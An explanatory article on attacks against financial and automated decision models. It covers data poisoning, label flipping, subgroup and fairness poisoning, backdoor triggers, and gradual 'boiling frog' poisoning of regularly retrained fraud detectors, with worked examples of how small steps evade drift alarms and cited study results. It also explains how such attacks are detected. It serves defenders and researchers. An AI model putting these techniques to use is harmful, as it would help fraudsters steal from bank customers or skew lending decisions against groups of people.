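# Covert Manipulation of Financial and Automated Decision Models: How It Is Done and How It Is Detected

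## How a decision model is built, updated and checked, and where it can be tampered with

A decision model is a trained model whose score or class determines or strongly influences a decision, such as whether to approve a loan or raise a fraud alert. Banks, insurers, trading firms and public bodies use them. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority surveyed financial firms for the Bank's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) and found that 75% already used some form of AI, up from 58% in 2022.

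Covert manipulation means altering a decision model, through its training data, its training process or its stored parameters, so that it gives wrong answers in cases the manipulator has chosen and works normally in all others. A manipulated loan model might approve weak applicants from one particular broker and treat everyone else as before. Adversarial machine learning is the study of such deliberate attacks on trained models. A taxonomy of these attacks by the US standards institute NIST (2025) dates the first attacks through training data to 2006 and 2008, against programs that recognised computer worms and spam. Attacks on financial models came later, and some features of finance help an attacker.

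### From data to decision

A bank that lends to private customers, for example, builds its decision model from tabular data. Each row is a past loan, and the columns, called features, hold details such as income, age, amount borrowed and missed payments. A further column, the label, records whether the borrower repaid or defaulted. Some of the values come from the applicant's form, some from the bank's accounts and some from a credit bureau.

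The modellers clean the table by deleting duplicates, filling gaps and dropping columns that predict little, and they set some rows aside. *Backdoor attacks on DNN and GBDT* (Kühlem, Otten and colleagues, 2024) tested attacks on two public sets of insurance records, using a common split of 80% of the rows for training, 10% for tuning and 10% for held-out testing. Held-out rows are not used to fit the model, so they give a fair estimate of how it handles new cases of the same kind.

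Modellers commonly fit one of two kinds of model to such a table. A gradient-boosted model is a sum of small decision trees, each a chain of yes-or-no tests on the features (income below £20,000? any missed payment?) that ends in a number. Training starts with one tree, computes how far its output is from the labels, fits a second tree to the remaining errors, adds a fraction of that tree's output to the total, and repeats this many times. A neural network passes the features through layers, each of which forms weighted sums of its inputs and applies a simple fixed nonlinear function to them. Training changes the weights in small steps that reduce the error on the training rows. Both methods produce a file of numbers, called parameters. Nobody writes the rule for approving a loan; it follows from the rows, the labels and the fitting procedure, so someone who can change the rows can change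 the rule without touching any code.

The model gives each new applicant a score, here the estimated probability of default (p), and the bank compares it with a cut-off. If the bank earns £800 on a repaid loan and loses £7,200 on a default, it breaks even when 800 × (1 − p) = 7,200 × p, which gives p = 10%, so it approves anyone who scores below 10%. Applicants who score exactly 10% lie on the decision boundary, the line in the space of inputs where the decision changes.

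Every cut-off trades one kind of error for another. In the vehicle-insurance test of Kühlem and colleagues, the tree model processed 1,542 held-out claims, of which 92 were fraudulent. It flagged 88 of the fraudulent claims, a recall of 95.7%, but it also flagged 639 honest ones, so its precision, the share of flags that were correct, was only 12.1%. Its accuracy, the share of all answers that were right, works out at 58%. A program that passed every claim would have caught no fraud, yet its accuracy would have been 94%.

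A payment-fraud model does a similar job much faster. *TRIDENT-Seq* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the one at Ant International, a payments company. For each new payment, the system retrieves up to 300 of the user's earlier payments, with amounts, times and details of the card, device and network, and a neural network turns this history into a risk score within 120 milliseconds. The company's previous system used gradient-boosted trees. The company ranks payments by score and intervenes on only the riskiest 0.5%, because interventions also get in the way of honest customers. The cut-off score therefore changes with the traffic. Labels come from later fraud reports and from chargebacks, in which the cardholder's bank takes the money back. These labels are scarce. The sampled training set for one digital-wallet business held 30,232 payments and 732 confirmed cases.

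Before release, people with some independence from the developers validate the model. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other US bank regulators, mentions out-of-sample tests, which use data kept out of training, and out-of-time tests, which use data from after the training period. Once the model is in use, the bank compares its outputs with actual outcomes.

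As customers, prices and fraudsters change, so does the relation between inputs and correct answers. This change, when it happens without tampering, is called concept drift. Firms respond by retraining the model, or fitting it again with newly collected data. Production systems commonly do this on a fixed schedule, according to *When to Retrain* (2026). Each retraining gives attackers the same opportunities to tamper that they had before the first release, and slow poisoning of fraud detectors relies on these repeated opportunities.

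### Three places to reach the model

The data is the part most exposed to tampering, because outsiders routinely supply it. When customers file applications, make payments or dispute them, they create records, and sometimes labels, that may later enter a training set. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on financial AI, stresses that attackers in finance often work through such legitimate channels. A broker or a local branch submits records for many customers at once. Data vendors also supply records, and FINOS, an open-source foundation for the finance industry, lists market data, credit references and watchlists among the outside feeds through which bad records can enter unnoticed. Inside the firm, an employee who labels cases can mark a fraudulent payment as legitimate, and an intruder with write access to the database can do the same in bulk.

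All of this is poisoning, which means adding or altering training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. The poisoning rate, the share of the training data that the attacker supplied or changed, can understate the attacker's influence. In the wallet data of Han and colleagues, changing 10 of the 732 fraud labels would alter 0.03% of the rows but 1.4% of the frauds, from which the model has to learn what fraud looks like.

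Fewer people can reach the training process, which includes the code that prepares the table, the software libraries, the settings and the machines that do the fitting. NIST treats control of source code as a separate attacker capability that covers third-party libraries, which are often open-source, and the random number generator. The modelling team has access to the training process, as does an intruder on its computers, but ordinary customers do not. A supplier that trains a model for a bank controls the whole process. When several firms train one model together by sending updates to a central server, each can influence the result.

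The last target is the stored model, which consists of the parameter file and, in practice, the cut-off that goes with it. Anyone who can edit either one can change decisions without touching the training data. That includes the engineers who release the model, an intruder on the server and a supplier before delivery, so a bank can buy a loan model that a dishonest supplier has already tampered with. Outside supply is common. A third of the AI uses that UK firms reported to the Bank of England came from third parties, and CMS's *BoE/FCA*, a law firm summary, puts the three largest suppliers' share at 44% of all reported model providers and 33% of data providers. According to the Federal Reserve guidance, a bank may never receive the code, data or method behind a vendor's product.

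### Threat models, and the difference between poisoning and evasion

Researchers define an attack precisely with a threat model, which states the attacker's goal, knowledge and access. NIST distinguishes three goals: making the system unusable, extracting private information from it, and making it produce outputs that serve the attacker, which NIST calls an integrity violation. Covert manipulation is an integrity violation, since engineers soon repair a system that visibly fails.

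An attacker's knowledge of a model ranges from white-box, where the attacker knows the training data and the model's design in full, to black-box, where the attacker knows almost nothing and can at most submit inputs and read the outputs. White-box studies test the worst case. An attacker with less knowledge can train a stand-in, called a surrogate model, on similar data and use it to predict how the target will react.

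Kühlem and colleagues work through a plausible case in which a broker or branch wants low premiums for its clients, because cheap contracts sell better and sales earn bonuses. The broker can add records but cannot see how the insurer prepares them, so the attack may fail. If the insurer deletes duplicates, repeated copies of a planted record disappear, and if it drops the values for a certain city, so does a pattern that depended on that city. A broker who can also query the model is much better placed. A success figure therefore holds only for the threat model it was measured under, and an experiment that assumes unrestricted write access to the training table is weak evidence of what a single customer could do.

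Poisoning changes the model, whereas evasion disguises the input and leaves the model as it is. NIST cites US prosecutors' account of a New Jersey man who wore wigs to get fake driving licences past the face-recognition service ID.me, as part of a $2.5 million unemployment fraud. A loan applicant who overstates income on a form does much the same thing. If someone kept an older version of the model, an investigator can run the case through it to help tell poisoning from evasion. The older version will probably make the same mistake if the input was disguised, but it should get the case right if it predates the poisoning.

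A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that makes a model give the attacker's chosen answer when an input contains a trigger, which is a particular feature value or pattern, and behave normally otherwise. An attacker who plants a backdoor through data must influence the training and later present an input containing the trigger. NIST notes that no other class of attack in the literature requires control at both stages.

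### Why the averages hardly move

Two figures describe how well a manipulation works. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on ordinary, unaltered inputs. The attack success rate is the share of the attacker's inputs that receive the answer the attacker wants. A covert attacker wants a high success rate and unchanged clean accuracy.

Suppose a model makes 1,000,000 decisions and gets 95% of them right, and a manipulation turns 100 of the right answers into wrong ones. Accuracy falls by 0.01 percentage points, to 94.99%. On a test set of 100,000 decisions, chance alone shifts the measured accuracy by about 0.07 points (one standard error), seven times as much. Discovery before release is even less likely if no row in the test set carries the trigger, because the measured accuracy then won't fall at all, even if the attack succeeds every time the trigger appears.

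Kühlem and colleagues saw this pattern when they added one fabricated record, with an understated claim amount, to 11,123 rows of health-insurance training data, a poisoning rate of about 0.009%. The predicted claim for that record dropped by half, while the models' overall error did not noticeably change. The test was easy because the same record was in the training data, and the attacks worked poorly on the vehicle-insurance fraud data. But the result shows that a steady average error is not evidence that a model hasn't been tampered with.

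Other measures are more sensitive. Suppose 2,000 of the million decisions concern frauds and the model catches 600 of them. Its recall is then 30%, close to the 28% Han and colleagues measured on the wallet business. If the manipulation lets 100 of those 600 through, recall drops to 25%. Anyone who tracks recall would notice the drop if they knew which payments were fraudulent.

### Outcomes that come late or never

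That knowledge takes time to arrive. In online shopping, cardholders must first realise that someone has misused their card and then file a dispute with their bank, as *Predictive Modeling with Delayed Information* (2018) explains. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) measured one card system and found that only 1% of compromised cards were blocked within an hour of the first fraud, 30% within a day, and the large majority within a week to ten days. Chargebacks take longer. Of those that Ant International eventually recorded for payments made in April and May 2026, 64% arrived within 30 days, 94% within 90 and 99% within 120. A firm that retrains its model monthly and includes its newest payments would therefore label many fraudulent payments as honest. The delay is longer still in consumer credit, at 12 to 36 months according to *Label-Free Detection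 of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026).

*Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) calls the time between a decision and its outcome the "blind period". Until outcomes are known, firms monitor the model's inputs and scores. In Solozobov's simulations on about 590,000 card transactions, this monitoring detected every shift in the inputs but missed a change in how the inputs related to fraud when the inputs looked the same.

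A bank observes repayment only for the applicants it accepted. If a manipulated model accepts people it should have refused, their defaults will eventually appear among the ordinary ones. But if it refuses people who would have repaid, no later record will show the mistake, and the next training set will have no repayment labels for them. Mullainathan and co-authors described this as the selective labels problem in a 2017 paper, which *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) cites in the context of fraud work.

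*Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) models a card system in which the fraud detector raises a small, fixed number of alerts a day and investigators label those transactions. According to *On some studies of Fraud Detection Pipeline and related issues* (2022), the other transactions get a true label only if the customer reports a problem, and some customers rarely read their statements. A fraudster who controls the paying account has no reason to report the payment, so it can stay recorded as legitimate and enter the next round of training with that label.

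## Poisoned training data that moves the decision boundary

False rows in a training table move the decision boundary just as true ones do, so an attacker can shift it without a trigger. Enough false rows about one kind of applicant will change the model's decision for every later applicant with similar details, including people who know nothing of the attack.

### One score band

Suppose a bank sorts past borrowers into bands by score and refuses new applicants in any band where 12% or more defaulted. One band holds 200 borrowers from a time when the bank lent more freely. Of these, 30 (15%) defaulted, so the bank refuses applicants in that band. Someone then adds 100 invented loans to the band, all marked as repaid. The band's recorded default rate falls to 30 / 300 = 10%, and the bank starts approving applicants in it. The real risk hasn't changed, so about 15 of every 100 new borrowers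 will default.

The file as a whole hardly changes. It grows from 50,000 loans to 50,100, still with 2,500 defaults, so the default rate falls from 5.00% to 4.99%. The bank's accuracy may even improve. If an approval counts as right when the borrower repays, and a refusal when the borrower would have defaulted, then refusing this band was right for 30 people in 200 and approving it is right for 170. On a clean test set with the same mix of borrowers, accuracy would rise by about 0.28 percentage points. Counting the loans in each band would make the change easier to see, because this band has grown by half.

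Adding rows takes more work than relabeling existing ones. The attacker needs at least 51 invented loans to bring the band's default rate below 12%, but could instead change 7 of the 30 defaults to "repaid" (23 / 200 = 11.5%). Researchers use the term label flipping for attacks that change only the labels.

Real models rarely treat each band separately. A decision tree comes close, because each end point outputs a number fitted to the rows that reach it. A linear model uses one set of weights for all borrowers, so false rows in one band also shift the scores in neighbouring bands, while the genuine rows in those bands counteract the shift.

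### The attacker's problem contains the bank's

Researchers state poisoning as an optimisation problem with two levels:

Choose P, with at most m rows, to maximise G(θ(P)),

where θ(P) is the value of θ that minimises L(θ; D ∪ P).

The second line describes the bank's training. D is the clean training table, P is the set of rows the attacker adds, and D ∪ P is the combined table. θ stands for the model's parameters, and L is the training loss, a total penalty for the model's errors on the combined table. Training picks the parameters with the smallest loss, θ(P), which depend on the rows the attacker added. The first line describes the attacker's choice of P. The attacker can add at most m rows, and G measures how far the trained model does what the attacker wants, for example the share of a broker's clients it approves. For label flipping, an altered copy of D replaces D ∪ P, and m limits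 the number of changed labels.

The nesting makes the problem hard because the attacker can judge a candidate P only by working out how it would affect training. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* is an early attempt to optimise poison this way, against a classifier that places its boundary to leave the widest gap between two classes. *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination* (2022) addresses the label-flipping version, in which the attacker picks the set of flips that causes the most errors. It uses approximate search because an exact answer would take too much computing.

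The attacker also rarely has the training data D. In *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020) assumed an attacker who can only add rows and has never seen the bank's table or parameters, but who has a separate sample from the same population and can train a surrogate model on it.

### Damage everywhere or in one place

Jagielski and colleagues measure an attack by two quantities. Target damage is the rise in the error rate among the cases the attacker cares about, and collateral damage is the rise among all others. If the target cases make up a share s of the total, the overall error rate rises by

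s × target damage + (1 − s) × collateral damage.

An attack on the whole model has s = 1, so all of its damage shows up in ordinary testing. *Detecting and Preventing Data Poisoning Attacks on AI Models* (2025) reports one such attack, which cut an insurance fraud model's accuracy from 97.2% to 74.5% and its recall from 88% to 47%. Anyone who validated that model would reject it. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) notes that victims of label flipping may also notice abnormal test errors, though only after they have spent the resources to train the model.

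When an attack targets one case or one subgroup, s is small. The band in the example held 200 of 50,000 borrowers, or 0.4%. If the error rate in a group of that size rose by 50 points and nothing else changed, the overall rate would rise by 0.2 points. Such an attack can stay covert if it also causes little collateral damage, which depends on how well the model can separate the group from everyone else.

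### Label flipping in fraud data

Researchers at the security company F-Secure compared the two kinds of attack on a model that predicts whether an online order will be paid for. Help Net Security's *How data manipulation could be used to trick fraud detection algorithms* describes the experiment. They generated a small artificial dataset, trained a linear regression and a support vector machine on it, and computed the most harmful points to add. With 100 poisoned points, the accuracy of the linear model fell from 91.5% to 56%, close to a coin toss, and that of the support vector machine from 95% to 81.5%. Forcing wrong answers on chosen orders took only 21 points for the linear model and 12 for the support vector machine. (The article calls this second attack a backdoor, but it describes no trigger.)

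The support vector machine withstood the general attack better than the model with a straight boundary, but it withstood the pinpoint attack less well. Its boundary can bend around a few odd points, whereas a straight boundary has to move as a whole. The dataset was too small and artificial for the counts to apply to a real shop, but the ratio between them is more informative. The covert pinpoint attack needed between a fifth and an eighth as many points as the conspicuous general attack.

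In *A Comparative Analysis of Backdoor and Label-Flipping Attacks on Credit Card Fraud*, Fashoto, Olamijuwon and colleagues (2025) tested data poisoning on a public set of card transactions from September 2013. Because fraud is rare in this data, they balanced the classes with SMOTE, which creates artificial fraud rows by interpolating between existing ones. They flipped the labels of 5% of the fraudulent and 15% of the legitimate training rows, either at random or strategically, and trained random forest, AdaBoost and XGBoost models, which each combine many decision trees. They measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a detector that catches every fraud without a false alarm. Strategic flipping did the most harm, lowering AdaBoost's score to 0.62.

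That result shows that which labels are changed matters, as well as how many. It is weak evidence about covert attacks, because no customer could relabel 15% of a card company's honest payments, and a routine test would catch the fall in the detector's overall performance.

### Aiming at a subgroup

Jagielski and colleagues tested subgroup poisoning on UCI Adult, a public table of US census records, with a small neural network that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They sorted people into 100 clusters of similar individuals, took members of one cluster from the attacker's own sample, and added them to the training table with the wrong label. With one false row per cluster member, the error rate rose by an average of 34 points in the five hardest-hit clusters and by 1.4 points elsewhere. A validator with a clean model could detect the 1.4-point increase on a large test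 set, but a bank that has only the poisoned model has nothing to compare it with.

With two false rows per member, the error in the worst-hit cluster rose by 66.7 points. Jagielski and colleagues report using 48 false rows in that case, but they also give the cluster's size as 48, which would mean about 96 false rows. This was the worst result among 100 clusters, so an attacker targeting a particular group should expect a smaller effect. When the researchers defined groups by education, race and gender instead, one false row per member raised the error in the five worst-hit groups by an average of 21 points.

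Some groups are much easier to attack than others. To find out why, Rose, Suya and Evans (2023), in *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks*, attacked linear models trained on the same census data. They targeted 2,736 groups, each defined by up to three features, and recorded how many poisoned rows it took before the model got at least half of the group wrong. Neither the group's size nor the clean model's accuracy on it predicted this number well. The best predictor was whether some other boundary would misclassify the group and still fit everyone else almost as well. An attacker can move the model to such a boundary more easily because the move barely worsens the fit to the other clean rows. In one artificial dataset, an attack that aimed for a boundary of this kind needed 87 poisoned rows, while one that aimed for a boundary with a poor fit elsewhere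 needed 647 to do the same damage to the same group.

The difficulty of the attack also depends on how much the two classes overlap in the clean data. Where they overlapped, nearly every group was easy to attack, and the hardest one in an example set of 2,000 rows took 70 poisoned rows, or 3.5%. Where the classes were well separated, the number of poisoned rows needed in one example ranged from about 5% of the table to almost 36%. Borrowers who repay and borrowers who default often have similar data, so loan data probably resembles the overlapping sets.

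Jagielski and colleagues also proved a limit on automatic defences. Suppose a table of n rows comes from k distinct subgroups, and the learning method decides each subgroup's answer using only that subgroup's rows. Then some attack with at most n/k rows will change the trained model more often than not. With 50,000 rows and 250 subgroups, that is 200 rows. This is because once a subgroup has as many false labels as true ones, there is no way to tell from the table which are true. The proof doesn't cover defences that involve people, who can check a sample by hand. Real models also fit its assumption only loosely, and in the experiments no subgroup fell to zero accuracy even with two false rows per member.

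### Widening the gap between groups

When the subgroup is defined by sex or ethnicity, the same attack produces discrimination. In the census experiment, adding two false rows per subgroup member lowered the model's accuracy for Black women with a high-school education from 91.4% to 76.7%.

Other researchers make the gap between groups the attacker's goal G. They commonly measure it in two ways. Statistical parity difference is the gap between two groups' approval rates, so rates of 70% and 50% give 0.20. Equalized odds difference is the larger of two gaps in approval rates, one among people who would repay and the other among people who would default. Both measures run from 0 to 1. *Poisoning Attacks on Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) optimised poisoned data to widen such gaps and found that the attack also worked when the attacker had only a substitute for the target model.

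Chan and Tong (2025), in *Adversarial Bias*, use a surrogate model to find members of the group the attack is meant to favour whom the model would refuse, and members of the other group whom it would approve. They add these people to the training data with the opposite label. Adding enough of them weakens the link between the outcome and features such as income, and strengthens the link with group membership. For naive Bayes, a simple classifier that treats features as independent, they prove that with unlimited rows the decisions depend only on group membership.

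The paper describes the attack as stealthy when nobody monitors fairness, but its main results offer little support for that. The attack added as many poisoned rows as there were clean ones. On a public set of German credit records, it widened a logistic regression's approval gap between genders by 0.78, but the model's accuracy fell by 23.5 points, and the other three models lost between 18.5 and 41 points. In the same comparison, an older attack from *Exacerbating Algorithmic Bias through Fairness Attacks* (2020), which plants mislabelled rows close to real members of a group, widened the logistic model's gap by 0.37 and lowered its accuracy by 6.5 points. A bank that compared approval rates by gender would easily notice a gap of either size.

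### Strength, stealth and survival

The rows that move a model furthest tend to be extreme, and *Attack Strength vs. Detectability Dilemma in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2018) notes that extreme rows are easy to spot as outliers. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) therefore treats the attack as a trade-off between damage and the risk of detection. In its example, poison placed close to the clean points does less damage per row but gets past TRIM, a defence that removes the rows a model fits worst.

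Poisoned data also has to survive the defender's attempts to repair the model. *Pick your Poison* (Lukas and Kerschbaum, 2023) measured how hard attacks were to detect and to repair in image classifiers with planted triggers. Its detectability score runs from 0.5, which is no better than chance, to 1, which means poisoned models are always distinguished from clean ones. With 5 poisoned images in a training set of 50,000, the attack succeeded 69% of the time at a detectability of 0.56. With 20 images, it succeeded 99% of the time, but detectability rose to 0.80. Attacks that used more poisoned images were harder to remove. When the defender briefly retrained the model on trusted images equal to 1% of the training set, removing an attack of 10 images lowered accuracy by about 1 point, and removing one of 2,000 lowered it by nearly 2. None of the data-poisoning attacks tested was both hard to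 detect and hard to repair.

Those figures come from images, and loan tables may give different ones, but the score band shows the same tension between avoiding notice and lasting. An attacker who adds the minimum of 51 invented loans enlarges the band by only a quarter. If the bank then deletes one of them, or adds a handful of honest loans with the usual 15% default rate, the band's default rate returns to 12% and the bank refuses applicants in the band again. Adding 100 invented loans enlarges the band by half, which is easier to notice, but the approval lasts until the bank has deleted 50 of them or added about 200 honest loans.

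### Who assigns the labels

The main practical obstacle to poisoning is that the bank, not the attacker, usually assigns the labels. A borrower can lie on a form, but the bank records whether the loan was repaid. The score band is especially hard for an outsider to poison because the bank refuses applicants in that band, so there are no new loans to repay. The 100 invented loans would have to come from an employee, an intruder or a supplier of loan histories.

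Outsiders have more influence over fraud data. According to F-Secure's *Data poisoning in action*, most attackers cannot alter stored labels directly, but a shopper can change an order's label from fraudulent to legitimate by paying late, or can tell customer support that the shop misjudged a transaction. The bank can also mislabel a transaction itself by accepting a fraud as legitimate.

*Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* (2023) lists further obstacles. An attacker has a limited number of cards and can neither see nor control many of the features, some of which the system computes from a card's past transactions. Feedback from investigators comes late, so the attacker learns little about how the model responded. How much these obstacles matter depends on the attacker's budget.

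Control over labels protects a firm only to the extent that their source is reliable. *Weaponizing Ground Truth* (2026) studied malware detectors whose developers take their labels from antivirus programs. The attacker plants variants of files that the antivirus program mislabels, and the detector learns from the wrong labels without the attacker having altered any of them directly. In tests with Microsoft Defender as the only source of labels, this made the detector pass malicious files and flag harmless files that the attacker had chosen. A lender that takes default records from a credit bureau, or fraud labels from a vendor, similarly relies on an outside judgement, although the experiment covered only malware.

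## Gradual manipulation of models that are regularly retrained

An attacker can get a bank to mislabel its own training data without altering its database. Suppose a criminal has taken over a customer's online account and sends himself a small transfer that resembles the customer's usual payments. The fraud detector accepts it, and unless somebody complains, the bank labels it legitimate and uses it in the next retraining. The retrained model accepts a slightly larger transfer, which the bank also labels legitimate, and the criminal can keep raising the amount.

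Each of these transfers is an evasion attack when the criminal sends it and becomes a poisoning attack when the model is next retrained. Gradual manipulation is poisoning spread over many retraining rounds, in steps small enough to look like concept drift. It works because a model retrained to keep up with customers' changing habits will also adapt to a fraudster who imitates such a change.

### A cut-off that rises 5% a week

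In a simple example, a bank's detector has a single rule, which flags any payment above a cut-off. Each week the bank retrains it by setting the cut-off 5% above the largest payment accepted in the past week. The largest honest payment is about €952 every week, so the cut-off stays at €1,000.

Then a fraudster makes one payment of exactly €1,000. The detector accepts it, and the next cut-off is €1,050. A payment of €1,050 in the following week raises it to €1,102.50. If the fraudster always pays exactly the current limit, the cut-off after n retrainings is

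€1,000 × 1.05ⁿ,

which comes to about €3,556 after 26 weeks. The first retraining adds €50 and the last adds €169, but no week's change exceeds 5%. An alarm that sounds when the cut-off moves by more than 10% in a week would stay silent for the whole half-year, though a comparison with a frozen baseline (a trusted early model that nobody updates) would show the rise. The 26 payments add up to about €51,100. With a fixed cut-off of €1,000, the same number of payments would have brought in €26,000.

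The example also shows what can stop the process. A fraudster who gets impatient and pays €1,200 in the second week triggers a flag. If a victim reports the payments, the bank relabels them as fraud and the cut-off falls back. If the fraudster skips a week, the cut-off also falls back to €1,000 at the next retraining, because this detector is trained on only one week of data. Real detectors use dozens of features and months of payments, so one payment a week would move them far less.

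### Boiling-frog poisoning of network detectors

*Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008) studies an early version of this attack, against a detector that monitors a backbone computer network for floods of traffic meant to knock a service offline. The detector measures the traffic volume on each of 54 links every five minutes. It uses principal component analysis (PCA), a standard statistical method, to find the four main directions in which these volumes normally vary together. It then splits each new measurement into a part along those directions and a remainder, and raises an alarm if the remainder is large.

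An attacker who plans to flood a route can first send junk traffic, called chaff, along it while the detector is collecting training data. The chaff makes traffic on the route vary more, which tilts the directions that PCA learns as "normal" towards that route. When the flood comes, most of it lies along a direction the detector treats as normal, and the remainder stays small.

When trained on clean data, the detector missed 4% of floods. A single week of chaff that added 10% to the traffic on the route raised that to 24%. Rubinstein and colleagues then increased the chaff slowly over several weeks, which they called the Boiling Frog strategy. When traffic grew by 5% a week for three weeks, the chance of evasion reached 50%. Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011) explain in *Adversarial Machine Learning* that the name comes from the folk tale that a frog will let itself be boiled if the water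 warms slowly enough.

Before each weekly retraining in the tests by Huang and colleagues, the operators removed everything that the current detector had flagged. This safeguard would have worked against a sudden burst of chaff, but the current detector had been trained on the previous week's chaff, so it let most of the slightly larger new amount through. Cleaning the data with the latest model gives little protection when the attacker has already influenced that model.

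Huang and colleagues compared four schedules, in which the chaff grew by 1%, 2%, 5% or 15% a week. The two faster schedules raised the miss rate substantially within a few weeks. The slower ones took many weeks to get as far but were harder to notice. Another paper on the same attack, *Stealthy poisoning attacks on PCA-based anomaly detectors*, reports that spreading the chaff over time greatly reduces the amount required and lengthens the attack only moderately. *Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009), by the same group, presents a defence for the detector.

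Two differences matter when applying these results to banks. An attacker spends resources on chaff and earns nothing from it until the flood, whereas disguised fraud makes money at every step. However, bank customers complain about missing money, while nobody complains about chaff.

### How much the model remembers

The speed of such an attack depends on how long old data stays in the training set. Nelson (2010), in *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*, illustrates the problem with a simple detector that accepts any point inside a sphere of fixed radius r around the average of its training data. An attacker who wants it to accept a target point far outside the sphere can submit points just inside the edge nearest the target. Each accepted point moves the average, and therefore the sphere, slightly closer to the target.

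Suppose the detector starts with n honest rows and keeps everything. The first false row moves the centre by r/(n + 1), the next by r/(n + 2), and so on, because each new row counts for less in a growing table. After m false rows the centre has moved by roughly

r × ln((n + m)/n).

If the detector keeps every row, moving its centre by three radii takes about (e³ − 1) × n false rows, where n is the number of rows it starts with. That is about 19,000 false rows if n is 1,000. If the detector instead keeps only 1,000 rows, and each new row replaces a randomly chosen old one, every false row moves the centre by an average of r/1,000, where r is the radius. This stays the same however long the attack lasts, so moving the centre by three radii takes about 3,000 false rows. Both figures leave out new honest rows, which would pull the centre back. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*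 works out the best attack on detectors of this type and derives bounds on how much it can achieve.

Training on a longer history of data makes a model harder to manipulate gradually, but it also makes the model slower to adapt to legitimate changes in behavior, so firms discard old data or give it less weight. If a bank phases out old data quickly to keep up with its customers, each payment a patient attacker makes has more influence on the model.

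### Slow preparation for a sudden failure

Accumulative poisoning also spreads its work over many updates, but it does most of its damage in the last one. *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data* (Pang et al., 2021) proposed it for models that update continuously on a stream of data. The attacker first feeds in altered samples that do little visible harm but make the model more sensitive to one particular batch of data. The attacker then submits that batch, and a single update ruins the model before anyone monitoring it can react. The method was better than simpler attacks at getting past anomaly detectors and limits on how far one update may move the model.

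Accumulative poisoning requires far more access than a bank's customer has. *Exploring Model Dynamics for Accumulative Poisoning Discovery* (2023) describes an attacker who interacts with the training process and adjusts the data to the model's current state. The attack also causes a severe drop in performance, which is easy to see. A fraudster gains more from a detector that keeps working for everyone else. The attack is still relevant to slow manipulation because it shows that a model can behave normally through a long series of updates while an attacker prepares it to fail.

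### A test on bank transfers

The most detailed test of gradual manipulation in finance is *Fraud Detection Under Siege* (Paladini, Monti and colleagues, 2023), a study from the Politecnico di Milano that simulated two months of attacks on fraud detectors for online banking. The researchers started with about 471,000 transfers that customers of an Italian bank made between October 2014 and February 2015, all of which experts had checked by hand and found legitimate. They added a small set of real fraud cases and a much larger number of synthetic ones, which brought the total to 475,767 transfers, about 1% of them fraudulent.

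They trained six detectors on this data: logistic regression, a support vector machine, a random forest, a neural network, XGBoost, and what they call active learning, which combines the random forest with a network that flags unusual payments. They tuned all six to treat a missed fraud as much worse than a false alarm. In ordinary testing, the detectors caught at least 90% of frauds, but only 12% to 21% of their alerts were correct.

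The detectors evaluate a transfer mostly using features computed from the customer's history, such as the total sent over the past week or the usual amount sent to a given country. Paladini and colleagues retrained the detectors every week or every two weeks and gave recent transfers more weight, so a six-month-old transfer counted 37% as much as a new one.

The simulated attacker has malware on the devices of thirty customers. He can watch their transfers and make new ones in their names, choosing the number, amounts and times, but he cannot set the history features directly or change any label. Before sending a transfer, he tests it on a surrogate model, and if the surrogate flags it, he lowers the amount or gives up. If the bank's detector accepts the transfer, it enters the next training set as legitimate, and the attacker tries to steal more in the next round. If the detector flags it,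 the bank blocks the account, and the study counts that customer as protected.

Paladini and colleagues varied how much the attacker knows and how quickly he raises amounts. A black-box attacker knows nothing about the detector and has only some of his victims' past transfers and an older set of bank data to train the surrogate on. A grey-box attacker also knows which features the detector uses and when the bank retrains it. A white-box attacker has a surrogate that is an exact copy of the detector. The "conservative" attacker aims to raise amounts by 75% a round, the "medium" one by 125% and the "greedy" one by 175%, each with an upper limit on the increase.

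### What the attackers took

When the attacker had limited knowledge, the detectors protected between 53% and 91% of the victims, in the sense that they caught the attacker at some point. In many cases they had already let several transfers through. The total stolen from the thirty customers, averaged over three simulated attacks, ranged from €41,995 to €388,342, or roughly €1,400 to €12,900 per victim. Detectors that caught at least 90% of ordinary frauds accepted between 49% and 83% of the transfers that the attacker had first tested on his surrogate.

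Results varied widely between models. The ranges below cover all three paces, with retraining every two weeks. The limited-knowledge columns combine the black-box and grey-box results.

| Detector | Victims protected, limited knowledge | Stolen, limited knowledge (€ thousand) | Stolen, full knowledge (€ thousand) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active learning | 83–90% | 47–63 | 213–328 |
| Random forest | 84–91% | 42–105 | 265–347 |
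| XGBoost | 62–77% | 117–265 | 363–468 |
| Neural network | 54–80% | 218–310 | 461–555 |
| Logistic regression | 53–70% | 188–388 | 362–871 |
| Support vector machine | 57–67% | 187–350 | 836–1,029 |

The attacker who knew the features and the retraining schedule did no better, on the whole, than the one who knew neither. He stole more at every pace only against the random forest. A surrogate with features of the attacker's own choosing served almost as well here, although *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* lists hidden features among the obstacles a fraudster faces. The attacker using that surrogate had a harder task, however, because it rejected about nine in ten of the transfers he considered.

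The detector protected none of the victims when the attacker had full knowledge of it. This follows almost directly from the set-up, because an attacker with an exact copy of the detector sends only transfers he knows it will accept. In this worst case, the attacker took between €213,000 and €1,029,000 over the two months, depending on the model and the pace.

Attackers who moved quickly usually stole more. When the model was retrained every two weeks, the greedy attacker stole the most in thirteen of the eighteen combinations of detector and attacker knowledge. The length of the simulation probably contributed, since an attacker with only eight weeks has little reason to be patient. One who plans to stay for years might do better with smaller steps.

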